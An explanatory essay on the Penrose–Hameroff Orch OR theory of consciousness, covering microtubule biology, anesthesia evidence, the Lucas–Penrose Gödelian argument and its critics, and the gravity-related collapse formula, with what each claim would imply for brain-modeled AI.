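# Microtubule Quantum Theories of Consciousness and What They Would Require of Brain-Modeled AI

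## What the theories claim and the concepts they use

Orchestrated objective reduction (Orch OR) is a theory of consciousness that the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose and the anesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff developed in the 1990s. They propose that moments of consciousness are quantum events in microtubules, which are protein tubes inside neurons and other animal cells. Some related proposals also link consciousness to quantum physics in microtubules but don't commit to the rest of Orch OR. For instance, in *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported*, the neuroscientist Wiest (2025) distinguishes Orch OR from the more general hypothesis that consciousness depends on a collective quantum state of microtubules, regardless of what ends that state.

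Most neuroscientists look for the basis of consciousness in neurons and their networks, not in the microtubules inside neurons. In the standard picture, a neuron adds up the signals it receives at its synapses and fires a pulse when the total passes a threshold, and consciousness emerges from such activity across large networks. Hameroff and Penrose (2014), in *Consciousness in the universe*, object that nobody has said which kind of activity gives rise to consciousness or how complex it has to be.

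The disagreement matters for any brain-modeled system, meaning an artificial system that copies a biological brain at some level of detail. On the standard picture, a copy of every neuron and synapse, with the right connection strengths and timing, should include everything needed for consciousness and behavior. On the microtubule theories, such a copy might not be conscious. It might also behave incorrectly, since Hameroff and Penrose think that events in microtubules influence when neurons fire. They estimate that a single neuron contains about a billion tubulins (the units from which microtubules are built) and that each could switch state ten million times a second. That makes 10^16 operations per second for one neuron, the same figure they get for the entire brain when they count only signals at synapses. The estimate assumes that tubulins process information, and most of the dispute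 is about whether they do.

### Microtubules

A microtubule is a hollow cylinder about 25 nanometers across. It is built from pairs of closely related proteins, alpha-tubulin and beta-tubulin, with each pair about 8 nanometers long. The pairs stack head to tail in columns, and usually 13 columns join side by side to form the tube, so one micrometer of microtubule holds roughly 1,600 pairs. Because all the pairs point the same way, the two ends of the tube differ. *The quantum-classical complexity of consciousness and orchestrated objective reduction* (Sergi, Messina and colleagues, 2025) describes a "plus" end, which typically grows faster, and a "minus" end, which the cell often anchors near its center.

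The ordinary functions of microtubules are undisputed. Linked by other proteins, they form a scaffold that gives the cell its shape. The motor proteins kinesin and dynein travel along them carrying cargo, including supplies for distant synapses. When a cell divides, it disassembles its microtubules and rebuilds them as a spindle, which pulls the two sets of chromosomes apart.

Mature neurons do not divide, so their microtubules can stay assembled for a long time. Microtubules in the axon (the neuron's output fiber) all point the same way, while those in the dendrites (the branches that receive input) are short and point both ways. Hameroff and Penrose think the mixed arrangement in dendrites suits learning and information processing. Sergi and colleagues, who are sympathetic to Orch OR, call that idea "still speculative".

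Folded tubulin contains oily pockets that keep water out. These pockets hold amino acids with ring-shaped parts, such as tryptophan, whose electrons spread out over the ring. Hameroff and Penrose locate the quantum states in their theory in these rings.

### Superposition, entanglement, collapse and decoherence

An electron has a property called spin, which acts somewhat like a tiny magnet with a direction. Measuring spin along the vertical axis always gives "up" or "down". An electron whose spin points sideways is in a *superposition* of the two, written as (up + down)/√2, and a vertical measurement gives each result half the time. The electron was not simply up or down before the measurement, because electrons in this superposition all give the same result when measured sideways, whereas an even mix of up and down electrons would give random results.

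*Entanglement* is a superposition that two or more particles share. Two electrons can be in a joint state in which neither has its own spin direction, yet their spins always come out opposite when measured along any axis, as long as it is the same for both. This holds at any distance, and Hameroff and Penrose cite a record of 143 kilometers at the time they wrote. Entanglement alone cannot carry a message, because each result looks random by itself. Orch OR relies on entanglement to join microtubules in many neurons into one state, and Hameroff and Penrose offer this as an explanation of why experience is unified.

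*Collapse* is the change from several alternatives to one. If a vertical measurement on the sideways electron gives "up", the superposition is gone, and every further vertical measurement also gives "up". Between measurements, quantum states change smoothly and deterministically according to the Schrödinger equation. A separate rule covers the random jump at a measurement, but quantum mechanics does not specify what counts as a measurement. Erwin Schrödinger illustrated the problem with a cat in a box that dies if a radioactive atom decays. His equation by itself puts the cat in a superposition of alive and dead. Physicists still disagree about what, if anything, is wrong with that description. Penrose proposes *objective reduction*, in which collapse is a physical event that gravity causes and that needs no observer.

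In *decoherence*, an object's superposition stops showing because the object becomes entangled with its surroundings. Suppose an air molecule bounces off the sideways electron, and the molecule's path afterwards depends on whether the spin was up or down. The two are now entangled, and the molecule carries a record of the direction. Sideways measurements on the electron alone now give random answers, just as for the half-and-half batch. Decoherence is easy to confuse with collapse, but nothing has selected "up" or "down". The time the superposition takes to stop showing in the electron is the coherence time.

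In Orch OR, a tubulin can act as a quantum bit, which Hameroff (2012) describes in *How quantum brain biology can rescue conscious free will* as being in the states 1 and 0 at once. This superposition has to stay isolated until gravity collapses it, but the inside of a cell is warm, wet and crowded with molecules that could become entangled with the tubulin. If that happens first, Hameroff and Penrose concede, the outcome is as random as in any ordinary measurement, and the special influence they hope to find in the collapse is lost in that randomness.

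### Why anesthetics count as evidence

Much of the biological argument for these theories comes from anesthesia. General anesthetics block consciousness selectively and reversibly while sparing other brain activity, as Craddock, Kurian, Preto and colleagues (2017) point out in *Anesthetic Alterations of Collective Terahertz Oscillations in Tubulin Correlate with Clinical Potency*. If researchers could identify the molecule an anesthetic has to act on, they would have found something consciousness depends on. This would not be enough to show that the molecule produces consciousness, since consciousness also depends on the blood supply.

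The oldest clue is the Meyer–Overton correlation. Around 1900, Hans Meyer and Ernest Overton found that the more soluble an anesthetic is in olive oil, the more potent it is. Roughly, a gas that dissolves twice as well in oil works at half the concentration. *A pressure-reversible cellular mechanism of general anesthetics* mentions a correlation coefficient of 0.997 from one experiment, and potencies that range over a factor of 100,000. The correlation holds among molecules that have little else in common.

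At first researchers thought the oil represented the fatty membrane around the cell. Then experiments showed that anesthetics can act directly on a protein, the enzyme that makes fireflies glow, as Bertaccini (2010) recounts in *The Molecular Mechanisms of Anesthetic Action*. Researchers turned to ion channels, proteins that let charged particles through the membrane and so control the neuron's electrical signals. In one experiment, a single mutation in a channel that responds to GABA, a signaling chemical that quiets neurons, made mice completely insensitive to the injected anesthetics propofol and etomidate. The same mutation protected them only partly against inhaled anesthetics, so the gases must have other targets. It is still unclear which targets matter most, according to the review *Therapeutic Values of General Anesthetics*.

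Wiest thinks that the correlation points to one main target, and that tubulin is a good candidate. He also observes that isoflurane acts fairly strongly on GABA receptors and cyclopropane hardly at all, yet half an effective dose of each, given together, works as one full effective dose. This is hard to explain if anesthesia works through GABA receptors alone, but it does not single out tubulin. The correlation implies that the relevant site is oily, and Wiest himself notes that inhaled anesthetics bind to oily pockets in a variety of proteins.

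The correlation also has exceptions. Bertaccini describes compounds that should be good anesthetics because they dissolve well in oil, but have little or no effect. Some anesthetics come in two mirror-image forms that are about equally soluble but differ in potency. He concludes that the binding site must be partly water-friendly. Potency is also an imperfect measure of unconsciousness. Its standard unit for inhaled anesthetics is the concentration at which half of patients do not move in response to a surgical incision, and a patient can lie still for reasons other than unconsciousness.

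Animal studies have a similar problem, since a mouse cannot report whether it was aware. Researchers mostly use the *loss of righting reflex*, meaning that the mouse no longer turns itself over when on its back, as a healthy mouse does at once. In *Euthanasia of laboratory mice*, the experimenter waits until the mouse has lain motionless for ten seconds, tilts the board under it until it rolls onto its side or back, and counts it as unconscious if it cannot right itself. The test is quick and needs no surgery. It detects a fairly light stage of anesthesia. *Volatile anaesthetic toxicity in the genetic mitochondrial disease Leigh syndrome* reports that mice stop righting themselves at lower doses than are needed to stop them reacting to a tail clamp.

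The test directly measures a reflex of balance and posture. Gao and Calderon (2020), in *Robust alternative to the righting reflex to assess arousal in rodents*, cite earlier work in which the reflex survived in rodents without a working forebrain and in others in a coma-like state. They also recorded from the motor cortex of mice waking from anesthesia or from a coma caused by low blood sugar. The first five times the mice righted themselves, the fast brain rhythms typical of waking were still weaker than normal. The animals then lay flat, unable to carry their own weight, and some rolled onto their backs again. One mouse righted itself nine times in this state.

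Gao and Calderon studied the return of the reflex, so their recordings do not directly show what happens as a mouse goes under anesthesia. But the anatomical point applies to the loss of the reflex as well. A drug that delays the loss may have preserved awareness for longer, or it may have acted on balance, muscle tone or the lower brain.

### How the theory developed

Hameroff was interested in microtubules well before he connected them to quantum physics. He recalls in *Orch OR* that, while working in a cancer laboratory as a medical student in the early 1970s, he saw how precisely microtubules separate chromosomes and wondered whether they process information. *Information processing in microtubules* (Hameroff and Watt, 1982) compared the tubes to switching circuits and parallel computers, and listed conscious awareness among the functions the comparison might explain. These early models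 used only classical physics. Hameroff's 1987 book *Ultimate Computing* even suggested downloading consciousness into arrays of microtubules.

More computing power inside the neuron did not explain why any of that computing should be conscious. Hameroff had no answer when someone pointed this out to him, and the same person told him to read Penrose's *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). Penrose argued there, and again in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), that human understanding is non-computable, meaning that no algorithm could reproduce it, however much time and memory it had. His argument starts from Gödel's theorem in mathematical logic, and he looked for the non-computable process in the collapse of quantum states. He lacked a brain structure where this could happen, and Hameroff suggested microtubules. *Orchestrated Objective Reduction of Quantum Coherence in Brain Microtubules* (1996) set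 out their joint theory.

Early versions of the theory had each tubulin switch between two shapes. The 2014 review instead uses only the orientation of electric or magnetic dipoles inside the protein, and Hameroff and Penrose favor the magnetic ones. They had previously matched the required coherence time to brain rhythms, which gives about 25 milliseconds for a 40-hertz rhythm. In the review they suggested that a ten-millionth of a second might be enough, which is 250,000 times shorter. They call the new scheme tentative and keep the old one alongside it, so a calculation that rules out one version may not rule out the other.

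### Three separate claims

Discussions of these theories often run together three claims that need different evidence:

- Microtubules affect consciousness.
- Quantum effects occur in microtubules.
- Those quantum effects are the basis of consciousness.

Microtubules could affect consciousness even if quantum states play no special role in the brain. They carry supplies to synapses, so a drug that disturbs them might also disturb signaling between neurons, and awareness along with it. Wiest considers this explanation for anesthesia and finds it unsupported at present, because isoflurane's known effects on synapses do not seem to involve microtubules, but he does not claim to have ruled it out.

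Every protein involves quantum effects in a weak sense, because chemical bonds are quantum phenomena. But Orch OR requires a superposition that spans a great many tubulins at body temperature and lasts long enough to have an effect. *Conscious active inference II*, a review by supporters of the theory, puts the existence of such a large-scale state in living animals first on its list of "dubitable points". Even a clear demonstration would not settle whether such a state produces consciousness, since few people conclude that plants are conscious from the evidence Hameroff and Penrose cite for quantum-coherent transport in photosynthesis.

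To show that quantum effects are the basis of consciousness, researchers would have to find that a quantum state extends across neurons, that it varies with what the person experiences, and that losing it causes the loss of consciousness. Sergi and colleagues acknowledge that entanglement of microtubules between neurons "has yet to be proven". Hameroff says that Orch OR would be effectively falsified if microtubules showed no quantum optical effects, or if anesthetics failed to dampen them. The opposite result would support the claim that quantum effects occur and show a correlation with anesthesia, but it would not establish that those effects are the basis of consciousness. Even if the dampening matched each drug's clinical potency, Hameroff would describe the effect as "a presumptive correlate of consciousness".

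The three claims would require very different things of a brain-modeled system. If microtubules merely influence neurons, a programmer can add that influence to the model as more biological detail. If quantum states are the basis of consciousness, it is an open question whether software that calculates those states is enough or whether the machine must physically have them. Only Penrose's further claim, that the collapse is non-computable, would rule out every program.

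## The mathematical argument that understanding cannot be computed

Penrose came to non-computability through mathematical logic, long before he had any view about microtubules. Penrose (1996) recalls a logic course he sat in on as a graduate student at Cambridge in the early 1950s. It turned him away from something close to "strong AI", the view that running the right program is enough for a mind. The course covered a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Penrose thinks the theorem shows that mathematicians can establish truths that no program could. Since mathematicians are physical objects, something physical in them would then have to be non-computable. The Oxford philosopher John Lucas published a similar argument in 1961, so the argument is usually named after both men.

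*Shadows of the Mind* (1994) sorts views about computation and consciousness into four positions:

- A: All thinking is computation, and carrying out the right computation is enough to produce awareness.
- B: The brain's physical activity produces awareness. A computer could simulate that activity, but the simulation would not be aware.
- C: The brain's physical activity produces awareness, and no computer could even simulate that activity properly.
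- D: Science cannot explain awareness at all, whether in physical or computational terms.

Penrose holds C. This is a riskier claim than B, because it implies that a program would sooner or later fail to behave like a conscious person, whereas B allows that an unconscious program could do everything a person does. D doesn't really belong on the same scale. The philosopher David Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, observes that A, B and C are about what produces awareness, whereas D is about what would explain it. Chalmers accepts both A and D.

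### Gödel's theorem

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of inference precise enough that a computer could check any proof in it and therefore list all its theorems one by one. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. According to the first incompleteness theorem, any consistent formal system that includes a certain amount of arithmetic contains statements it can neither prove nor disprove (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*).

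Gödel numbered statements and proofs so that a statement about whole numbers could also be a statement about what a system proves. For a formal system F, he constructed a sentence G(F), which amounts to "F does not prove G(F)". If F proved G(F), it would also prove the negation of G(F), because F has enough arithmetic to confirm that the proof exists. A consistent F therefore doesn't prove G(F), which is what G(F) states, so G(F) is true.

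Penrose prefers a version that goes back to Alan Turing and deals with computations that never stop, such as a search for an odd number that is the sum of two even numbers. Let A be a procedure that takes a program number q and an input n, and stops only when it has established that program q never stops when run on n. Assume that A is never wrong.

Running A on the pair (n, n) is a computation that depends only on n, so it must appear somewhere in the numbered list of all programs, say as program k. Now let n be k. Program k run on input k is the same computation as A run on (k, k). If this computation stopped, A would have established that it never stops, which is impossible. So it never stops, and A never establishes this, although a person can see it by following the reasoning, which relies on the assumption that A is never wrong.

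### The Lucas–Penrose argument

1. Suppose an algorithm F captures a mathematician's reasoning, meaning that F prints exactly the arithmetic statements she could ever prove.
2. She knows that her methods of proof are sound, meaning that they lead only to truths.
3. She knows that F captures those methods, so she knows that F is sound.
4. A sound system is consistent. Using Gödel's theorem, she concludes that G(F) is true and that F never prints it.
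5. She has now proved an arithmetic statement that F never prints, which contradicts the supposition that F prints everything she can prove.
6. The same reasoning works against any algorithm, so none captures her reasoning.

She has to know that F is consistent, not just that G(F) is true *if* F is consistent. Chalmers points out that F can prove this conditional too, so it gives her no advantage over F. Without the knowledge she claims in steps 2 and 3, the argument shows only that mathematicians do not rely on an algorithm they can know to be sound. Penrose notes that none of the nine commentators he was answering disputed this weaker result. But it still allows that mathematicians rely on an algorithm whose soundness they cannot establish.

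Gödel was more careful than Lucas or Penrose. Feferman (1995), in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument*, quotes his conclusion from a 1951 lecture that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, or there are "absolutely unsolvable" problems about equations in whole numbers. Gödel's theorem does not establish which is true. *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* (2018) defines the first alternative to mean that no idealized finite machine has the same mathematical outputs as the idealized human mind. Lucas and Penrose claim that the theorem proves this alternative.

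### Could she know which algorithm she is?

If scientists studied her brain, gave her a description of F and convinced her that it captures her reasoning, she might well conclude that G(F) is true. Chalmers argues that she would then be using evidence from outside F. A contradiction arises only if she can identify F using only F's own resources, which would mean finding out by introspection which program she is. Chalmers sees no reason to think anyone could do that.

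Penrose therefore needs her to recognize that F is sound just by examining it. In *Shadows* he argues that she could, because F consists of axioms and rules. She could see that the axioms are true, he says, and he finds it hard to believe that mathematicians depend on rules they would doubt if they inspected them.

This might be convincing if F looked like a logic textbook, but F could also be a simulation of an entire brain that takes in a statement and eventually answers yes or no. Logicians can convert any such program into axioms and rules, but Chalmers points out that the resulting rules might be as complicated as the program. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a program as long as the New York telephone book. A formal system could have the rule "run this program and accept whatever it prints". No one could tell by reading the program whether everything it prints is true, even though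 the rule isn't dubious in the way a bad inference is. Putnam complained that Penrose had considered programs simple enough to understand completely and programs too long to write down, but had missed the ones in between.

Penrose has two replies. One is that evolution is unlikely to have produced the algorithm, because it would have to deal correctly with mathematics beyond the standard axioms of set theory, and skill at this gave our remote ancestors no advantage. He finds it more believable that natural selection favored a general ability to understand, which he takes to be non-computable. He argues only that such an algorithm is implausible, and says himself that he did not show it to be logically impossible. The argument also does not obviously favor his side, since a general ability that evolved for other purposes could be computable too.

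His other reply is that nobody needs to understand the finished program. If engineers built a robot mathematician by machine learning or simulated evolution, they would know the procedures they had used, even if the resulting program was tangled. From those procedures, he argues, one could construct the formal system that corresponds to the robot's mathematics. But one could construct that system without being able to see that it is sound, and knowing how a network was trained is not enough to determine whether it will ever assert a falsehood. To address this problem, Penrose relies on a second argument, in which the robot or the mathematician reasons about what would follow from being a given system.

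### The second argument in *Shadows of the Mind*

Penrose was surprised that only Chalmers among his commentators had engaged with what he considered the central new argument of the book. In the 1996 restatement, "I am F" is shorthand for "F contains every method of proof that humans could in principle use":

1. Suppose that I am F. I don't need to know that this is true.
2. My methods of proof are sound, so on this supposition F is sound.
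3. Let F′ be F with the extra assumption "I am F". On the same supposition F′ is sound too, because adding a truth to a sound system keeps it sound.
4. So G(F′) is true, and F′ cannot prove it.
5. But I have just derived G(F′) from the assumption that I am F, and everything I can derive from that assumption should be within reach of F′.
6. This is a contradiction, so I am not F.

She no longer has to find out which program she is or check that it is sound. If the argument works, it also refutes computationalists who hope that neuroscience will one day identify F. Chalmers thought the argument avoided the obvious flaws of earlier versions.

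He objects to her certainty that she is sound. He shows, with an argument he credits largely to Daryl McCullough, that this certainty leads to a contradiction even if no algorithm is involved. The argument uses a sentence G that is true exactly when she does not believe G. She can reason, "If I believed G, I would also believe that I believe it. But I would see that G implies that I don't believe it, so my beliefs would be inconsistent. I am certain that they are consistent, so I don't believe G, and G is therefore true." She now believes G, so by the same reasoning her beliefs are inconsistent.

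This reasoning does not assume that a program produces the reasoner's beliefs. Chalmers concludes that Penrose should instead have rejected the premise that we can be unassailably certain of our own soundness, though we may in fact be sound.

Penrose answers that the contradiction comes from letting the reasoner assert things with certainty on any subject. He restricts the argument to statements that a particular computation never stops. Imagine a being that asserts every true statement of this kind and no false ones. It can trust itself without contradiction, because "I do not believe G" is not a statement about whether a computation stops, so it never has to assert or deny it. No algorithm could do what this being does. If its beliefs came from an algorithm, "I do not believe G" would be equivalent to the statement that a certain search never stops, and the contradiction would return. Penrose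 takes this to show that the original contradiction came from assuming the reasoner's beliefs were computable.

The reply shows that a non-computable mind could trust itself without contradiction, but not that human mathematicians have this kind of mind. A computationalist can say that a mathematician's trust in all the methods she might ever use is a reasonable opinion supported by a good record, not something she has proved. Penrose finds that incredible, because the whole point of a proof is to produce belief. The disagreement is over whether trusting each proof one accepts amounts to certainty about every proof one could ever accept.

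Logicians have since tried to write out the second argument in full. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, finds that it requires notions of truth and provability that can apply to statements containing those same notions. Without restrictions, such notions produce paradoxes like "this sentence is false". Koellner proves Gödel's either/or conclusion in one natural system that handles these paradoxes. Stern argues in *Penrose’s New Argument and Paradox* that no consistent theory allows a straightforward formalization of the argument. Stern constructs a theory in which Penrose's general strategy succeeds, but considers the result implausible.

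### Are mathematicians consistent?

Gödel's theorem does not limit an inconsistent system, because such a system proves every statement, including G(F). Mathematicians contradict each other and themselves. Alfred Kempe published a faulty proof that four colors are enough for any map, and Gottlob Frege based his account of arithmetic on a theory that turned out to be inconsistent. The argument would not apply to a program that imitated such people, including their errors.

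Penrose replies that mathematicians can correct their errors, and that he is concerned with what they could perceive in principle. Putnam answered that a program that imitates people who correct themselves must be able to withdraw earlier outputs, and that Gödel's theorem does not apply to such programs in the usual way, since it concerns systems that never withdraw a theorem. More importantly, he argued that an idealized mathematician is a standard that people try to meet. If no program meets that standard, nothing follows about the physics of actual brains, which don't meet it either.

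Penrose partly grants the second point. He admits that it may seem "not unreasonable" that real mathematicians are computational while the ideal they strive for is not. He then asks how computational mathematicians could recognize and approach such an ideal. But a program can approach it by accepting ever stronger axioms and checking ever more proofs. Like mathematicians so far, it can do this without reaching every truth.

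Chalmers does not rely on human error to answer the argument, although that would be the easiest reply for a defender of AI. If inconsistency were the argument's only flaw, he says, people could see the truth of Gödel sentences only *because* their reasoning is unsound, which he finds hard to believe.

Feferman also thinks a computational model of the mind is extremely implausible, but he lists technical errors in *Shadows*. For example, Penrose wrote that adding G(F) to any consistent system F keeps it consistent. Feferman's counterexample is ordinary arithmetic plus the false axiom "arithmetic is inconsistent". This system is consistent, but adding the assertion of its consistency produces a contradiction. Penrose accepted the main corrections, and Feferman agrees that they do not by themselves undermine Penrose's case.

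Feferman doubts that Gödel's theorem supports the conclusion. Mathematicians find proofs through experience, rough reasoning and insight, which is nothing like a mechanical search through all possible proofs. He thinks this is enough to show that mathematical thinking, as it actually happens, is not mechanical. But it is weak evidence for non-computability, because a program need not search blindly either. Feferman also disputes that a mathematician can accept G(F) only by understanding what F is about and seeing that its axioms are true. Logicians sometimes establish the consistency of one system by reducing it to another that they have better reason to trust.

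### From "not computable" to new physics

Even if the argument worked, it would not lead to standard quantum mechanics, because standard quantum mechanics is computable. A program can follow the Schrödinger equation for a finite set of particles to any desired accuracy. Describing a general state of just 300 two-state particles takes about 2 × 10^90 numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe, but computability does not depend on how much time or memory a program needs. A quantum computer would solve some problems much faster, but an ordinary computer could eventually solve them too.

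The random results of quantum measurements don't help Penrose's argument either. A program with a source of random numbers can reproduce the statistics of those results, and random choices would be a strange basis for mathematical insight.

So he needs physics that nobody has yet discovered. His candidate is objective reduction, the gravity-related collapse of a superposition, and he expects the choice of which alternative results to be non-computable. He calls his reasons for expecting this "admittedly far from conclusive". In a very similar proposal by the physicist Lajos Diósi, the outcome is purely random. Experiments that confirmed gravity-related collapse would therefore not show whether anything non-computable happens in the brain.

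It isn't clear how anyone would observe non-computability directly. Penrose compares it to determinism, which physicists also can't observe directly. They test a theory through its other predictions and then work out mathematically whether it is deterministic. This would be a good answer, but it requires a theory to test, and there isn't one.

Penrose's argument also requires more than physics that an ordinary computer cannot simulate. Suppose the brain contained a device that could tell, for any program, whether it eventually stops, which no ordinary computer can do. Turing's reasoning applies just as well to a computer equipped with such a device, and to more powerful devices that answer the same question about those computers. Penrose accepts that the missing physics must go beyond all of these, into what he calls "very nebulous areas of mathematical logic". One could also take this as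 a sign that the argument proves too much, since it would rule out almost any exact description of how a mathematician thinks.

The argument is about mathematical understanding, and Penrose extends it to consciousness by adding that understanding requires awareness. Chalmers replies that it is no easier to see why a quantum process in microtubules should produce experience than why a computation should. Elsewhere he describes a temptation to suppose that consciousness and quantum mechanics share a source because both are mysterious. DeBrota and List (2026), in *Consciousness, Quantum Mechanics, and the Limits of Scientific Objectivism*, cite this remark but note that Chalmers also takes some possible connections seriously.

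### What position C predicts

Position C has consequences for behavior, and therefore for any simulated brain. The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected that everything a person ever says or writes is finite, so some program could reproduce it, if only from a stored list. Penrose replied that the list would have to cover every question someone might have asked, which makes it exponentially longer than anything the person actually says. Whoever compiled it would also need to understand mathematics to put in the right answers. He expected that careful enough questioning would usually reveal a computer's lack of understanding. He also did not believe a program could manage the fluent, intelligent-sounding conversation of the robot in *Shadows*.

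Programs now hold such conversations and can solve difficult mathematical problems. This counts against Penrose's prediction if he meant that programs would fall visibly short in conversation or at mathematics. He could answer that the programs draw on the understanding of the people whose writing they learned from, although that would be harder to defend for a problem nobody had solved before. These successes do not affect the formal argument, because it concerns everything an idealized mathematician could ever prove, and no finite number of solved problems shows that a program can match that.

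## How gravity-related collapse is supposed to produce conscious moments

Penrose's argument calls for a physical process whose outcome no algorithm can reproduce. Orch OR places this process in the dendrites and cell bodies of neurons, where incoming signals add up before a neuron fires. Hameroff and Penrose describe one conscious moment roughly as follows:

1. Signals at the synapses set the starting states of tubulins in nearby microtubules.
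2. The tubulins enter superpositions of two dipole orientations. (A dipole here is either a separation of positive and negative charge or a tiny magnet.) Each orientation shifts the protein's atomic nuclei by a minute distance, so two arrangements of mass are in superposition as well.
3. Entanglement joins the tubulins along one microtubule, then across many microtubules, and then across neighboring neurons. The joint state changes according to the Schrödinger equation, which Hameroff and Penrose regard as a form of quantum computation.
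4. Once enough mass has been in superposition for long enough, gravity collapses the entire state at once, and every tubulin ends up in a definite state. This collapse is the conscious moment.
5. The new tubulin states make the neuron more or less likely to fire, and they can also strengthen or weaken synapses.

In the original version, this cycle repeats about 40 times a second. The microtubules alternate between being isolated and exchanging signals with the rest of the cell, because if they stayed isolated they could neither receive input nor affect anything else.

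Parts of this theory start from ordinary biology. When a synapse is active, calcium flows in and activates an enzyme called CaMKII. In molecular models, the enzyme's six leg-like parts match the spacing of tubulins in the microtubule wall, so it could chemically mark several of them at once. Hameroff and Penrose rely mainly on gap junctions, channels that connect the interiors of adjacent cells, to explain how entanglement could spread between neurons. Gap junctions help neurons synchronize their electrical activity, but nobody has shown that entanglement passes through them.

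As evidence for the influence on firing, they cite recordings from the cortex of awake animals, in which a neuron's firing threshold varied from one pulse to the next by more than the standard model predicts. They suspect that microtubules cause this variation. The recordings are consistent with an unknown influence on firing but don't show what it is.

### What "orchestrated" adds

On Penrose's proposal, objective reduction happens wherever enough mass is in superposition, including in rocks and air, so it would not be unique to brains. Hameroff and Penrose attribute a tiny "proto-conscious" experience, without meaning or memory, to every such event. Sergi and colleagues compare these events to the sounds of musicians tuning their instruments separately.

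When a superposed object becomes entangled with its surroundings, the surroundings usually contain most of the displaced mass, so they trigger the collapse and make its outcome random. For a collapse to be orchestrated, Hameroff and Penrose therefore require the superposition to carry and process organized information, and to stay isolated until it reaches the threshold by itself.

The theory therefore needs orchestration to explain why a brain is conscious and a rock is not. Sergi and colleagues list processes that might orchestrate the quantum state, such as synaptic activity, membrane voltage, calcium waves and the proteins attached to microtubules. They looked for theoretical or computational studies of how such processes would steer that state but found none. Orchestration is also physically difficult because the cell has to influence the tubulins without keeping a record of which state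 they are in, which would cause decoherence. Sergi and colleagues suggest equations that treat the microtubule as quantum and its surroundings as classical, and they hope others will use them to simulate orchestration.

As *Quantum theories of consciousness* points out, a further gap is that nobody has stated a rule for which collapses go with which experiences, such as the redness of red. A complete physical account of the five steps would not supply one.

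### The collapse formula

According to general relativity, mass curves spacetime. An object in a superposition of two positions should therefore put spacetime into a superposition of two slightly different curvatures. Penrose argues that there is no exact way to match moments in one of these spacetimes with moments in the other. But quantum mechanics defines energy through the way a state changes over time, so if time is ambiguous, the energy of the superposition is uncertain. An unstable atomic nucleus also has an uncertain energy, and the larger the uncertainty, the sooner it decays. Penrose applies the same relation to the superposition:

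τ ≈ ħ/E_G

Here τ is the average time until collapse, and ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05 × 10^-34 joule-seconds. E_G is the gravitational self-energy of the difference between the two mass distributions. To calculate it, one subtracts one distribution from the other at every point in space. Curceanu, Bortolotti and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?*, write it as

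E_G = (G/2) ∬ δρ(r) δρ(r′) / |r − r′| d³r d³r′

where G is the gravitational constant and δρ(r) is the difference in density at the point r. If the two distributions coincide, δρ is zero everywhere and the superposition never collapses. If they are two copies of one object in different places, E_G is the energy it would take to pull one copy away from the other against their mutual gravity. Diósi had arrived at the same formula by another route. Published versions differ by a factor of 8π, or about 25, so any number calculated from the formula is only a rough guide.

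Hameroff and Penrose estimate that a single isolated electron could stay in superposition for thousands of years or more, while a superposed ten-kilogram cat would collapse in far less than 10^-43 seconds. These times are averages. In the current form of the proposal, the exact moment of collapse is random, like the decay of a radioactive atom. The non-computable part is supposed to be the choice between the superposed alternatives.

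### How many tubulins one moment takes

For a conscious moment of 25 milliseconds, the formula gives E_G ≈ (1.05 × 10^-34)/0.025 ≈ 4.2 × 10^-33 joules. For 500 milliseconds, it gives a twentieth of that, about 2.1 × 10^-34 joules. The random thermal energy of a single molecule at body temperature is about 4 × 10^-21 joules, a trillion times the first figure. Hameroff and Penrose reply that E_G does not have to overcome thermal energy, because it is an uncertainty that determines when the collapse happens and does not exert a force.

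The number of tubulins needed to supply this energy depends on the distance between the two copies of each tubulin. Hameroff and Penrose considered a displacement of the whole protein, of its atomic nuclei, and of the protons and neutrons inside the nuclei. They chose the nuclei and assumed a separation of 2.5 femtometers (millionths of a nanometer), the radius they use for a carbon nucleus. Each carbon nucleus of mass m then contributes roughly Gm²/a, where a is that radius, or about 1.1 × 10^-47 joules. A 25-millisecond moment therefore needs about 4 × 10^14 nuclei.

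Hameroff and Penrose conclude that about 2 × 10^10 tubulins must be in superposition together. One tubulin pair weighs about as much as 9,000 carbon atoms, so the two numbers agree to within a factor of about two. They estimate that a superposition lasting 500 milliseconds needs only about 10^9 tubulins.

Hameroff and Penrose then suppose that 0.1 percent of the billion tubulins in a neuron take part, or a million per neuron. The 25-millisecond moment would involve 20,000 neurons, and the 500-millisecond moment about 1,000. They note that neuroscientists have independently estimated that groups of 10,000 to 100,000 neurons take part in conscious activity. The match is not strong evidence, because nobody has measured the 0.1 percent figure. At 1 percent, the 25-millisecond moment would involve 2,000 neurons, and at 0.01 percent it would involve 200,000.

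The calculation also treats each nucleus as a compact ball with a sharply defined position, but in quantum mechanics that position is blurred, usually over a region much wider than the nucleus. If the blur is much wider than the 2.5-femtometer shift, the two copies overlap almost completely and the difference between their mass distributions nearly disappears. E_G is then roughly inversely proportional to the cube of the blur's width. Hameroff and Penrose acknowledge large uncertainty about how blurred the nuclei are but give no figure for tubulin.

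### From shape changes to dipoles

*Quantum Models of Consciousness from a Quantum Information Science Perspective* (2025) describes the two tubulin shapes in the 1990s versions as already depending on dipole forces in the protein's ring-shaped amino acids. Shape changes are a problem because they move whole atoms, which takes energy and produces heat. The 2014 version drops the shape changes and keeps only the dipoles.

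An electric dipole appears when electrons shift toward one side of the rings. Hameroff and Penrose estimate that when an electron moves by a nanometer, a nearby carbon nucleus may move by a few femtometers, and they use this to justify the nuclear separation in their calculation. The magnetic dipoles they now favor come from spin. But reversing a spin does not obviously move any mass, and the collapse formula depends entirely on mass. They concede that the effect of magnetic dipoles on the position of nuclei is "less clear", so they have not worked out E_G for the version they prefer.

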